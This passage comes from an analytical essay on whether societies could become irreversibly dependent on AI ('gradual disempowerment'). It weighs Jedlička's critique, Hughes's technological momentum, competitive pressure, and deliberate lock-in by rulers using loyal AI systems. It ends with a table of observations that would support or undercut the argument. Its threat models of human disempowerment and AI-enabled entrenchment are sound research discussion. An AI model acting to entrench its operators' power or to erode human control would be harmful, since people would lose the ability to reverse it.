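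Jedlička also uses path dependence to support his case. If early decisions can change how a technology develops, it is odd to predict a single outcome for the whole world. His example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, in which Parliament intervened in a dispute between railway companies. He adds that predictions can be self-defeating, since a widely believed forecast of disempowerment might provoke the laws and protests that prevent it.

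The complaint about feedback is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether the state could restrain companies, and they explain why they expect these restraints to fail. But they describe very little open conflict, and Jedlička is right that a society would be unlikely to lose its livelihood and influence quietly.

But conflict does not guarantee a better result. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking often did not last, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. If he is right, a single worldwide outcome is less likely, but disempowerment remains possible in any particular country.

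Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries may not stay on different paths. If the countries that delegate most become the richest and best armed, the others may have to follow or accept their dominance. This depends on how large an advantage delegation brings and how quickly. A country could probably give up half a per cent of growth a year for decades, but it may have to delegate if it cannot defend itself otherwise.

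### Is lock-in a mild form of determinism?

A critic might say that lock-in only delays determinism, since people are free at the start and trapped afterwards. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power systems, proposed a middle position called technological momentum. He argued that society can shape a technological system quite easily while it is young. Once the system matures, it has expensive equipment, trained staff and organisations with an interest in its survival, and it affects society more than society affects it.

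Hughes thought that people could still redirect a mature system, despite its momentum, by putting pressure on many of its parts at once. After the oil embargo of 1973, higher petrol prices, foreign competition and new laws together pushed American carmakers towards smaller and more efficient cars.

His account fits AI better than Arthur's models do in one respect. Nobody in Arthur's basic model has an interest in keeping others locked in, whereas companies that have spent heavily on AI have strong reasons to oppose restrictions. Jedlička would still object if a scenario made momentum the main cause, since he considers that a weaker form of determinism. His objection is fair when a writer treats momentum as a reason to stop asking what people might do, but less fair when the writer identifies who benefits, what changing course would cost and who could pay.

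An explanation based on competition is more likely to be deterministic than one based on lock-in. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition limits what is possible on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a time. If every history leads to the same result, as in the example of the law firms, competition has replaced technology as the force that nobody can resist.

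But people can change what competition rewards. In 1842 the British Parliament banned boys under ten from working underground in mines. Once inspectors enforced the law, a mine owner who stopped employing them no longer had to worry about rivals who still did. No parliament has authority over all nations, so military uses of AI are the hardest case for this answer.

### When someone wants the lock-in

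Some writers use "lock-in" for a different danger. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, defines it as some feature of the world, usually a bad one, becoming stable for centuries or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses related possibilities in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He believes events this century could settle much of how good or bad the distant future will be. He estimates that they will reduce the expected variance in its value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

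Forethought's summary *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several possible mechanisms for lock-in, including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and a worldwide concentration of power. At present, a dictator who wanted to fix a country's laws forever would have to trust successors and soldiers who might change their minds. Loyal AI systems could remove that dependence.

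Nobody has to enforce the lock-in described in the five-step argument, whereas a dictator's laws last because someone punishes those who disobey. People can escape a standard that nobody defends just by coordinating, but a coordinated group may still lose to a government with automated police. Studies of keyboards and railway gauges therefore provide little evidence about how long deliberate entrenchment could last.

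The two dangers could still be connected. Ordinary dependence on AI might give a few people enough power to entrench themselves. The loss of control would then begin without anyone intending it, and those people would deliberately make it permanent. This is a more plausible route to permanence than lock-in alone, because the people in charge would have a reason and the means to block every later attempt to reverse it.

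### What would count as evidence

The argument makes claims that researchers could check before the outcome is settled.

| What to observe | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast people regain skills after giving up AI | Recovery takes far longer than the loss did | Most people recover within months |
| Organisations that try to do without AI altogether | They are determined and well funded, and fail | They succeed at a moderate cost |
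| Laws that limit delegation | Governments exempt most users because services can't run otherwise | The limits hold and services continue |
| Companies and countries that keep people in charge | They lose business or security to those that don't | They keep up, or make fewer costly mistakes |
| Governments that live mainly on taxes from AI | They take less notice of citizens without jobs | They treat those citizens as well as before |
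| Lasting public opposition to some use of AI | It has no effect on that use | Companies or governments change course |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These would help track how far delegation has gone. But all of them could rise in a society that could take the work back at any time, so they cannot show whether a society depends on AI or just finds it convenient.

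Attempts to stop using AI are more informative if they last long enough and don't just replace one supplier with another. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic does not qualify, because its staff went on using AI from other companies. The drills that Park and colleagues recommend could provide evidence as well as practice. A hospital that worked without AI for one day a month would learn what it was losing. If its results on those days steadily declined, it would have a warning while it still had experienced staff to retrain the others.

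In the model by Park and colleagues, skills collapse suddenly, whereas a simpler account of skill loss would predict a steady decline. Researchers could look for a sudden collapse by comparing professions in which AI has reached different levels of performance. If they found one, it would be a strong reason to act before AI in other professions reached the level at which skills collapsed. A gradual decline would give people more time to notice and respond.
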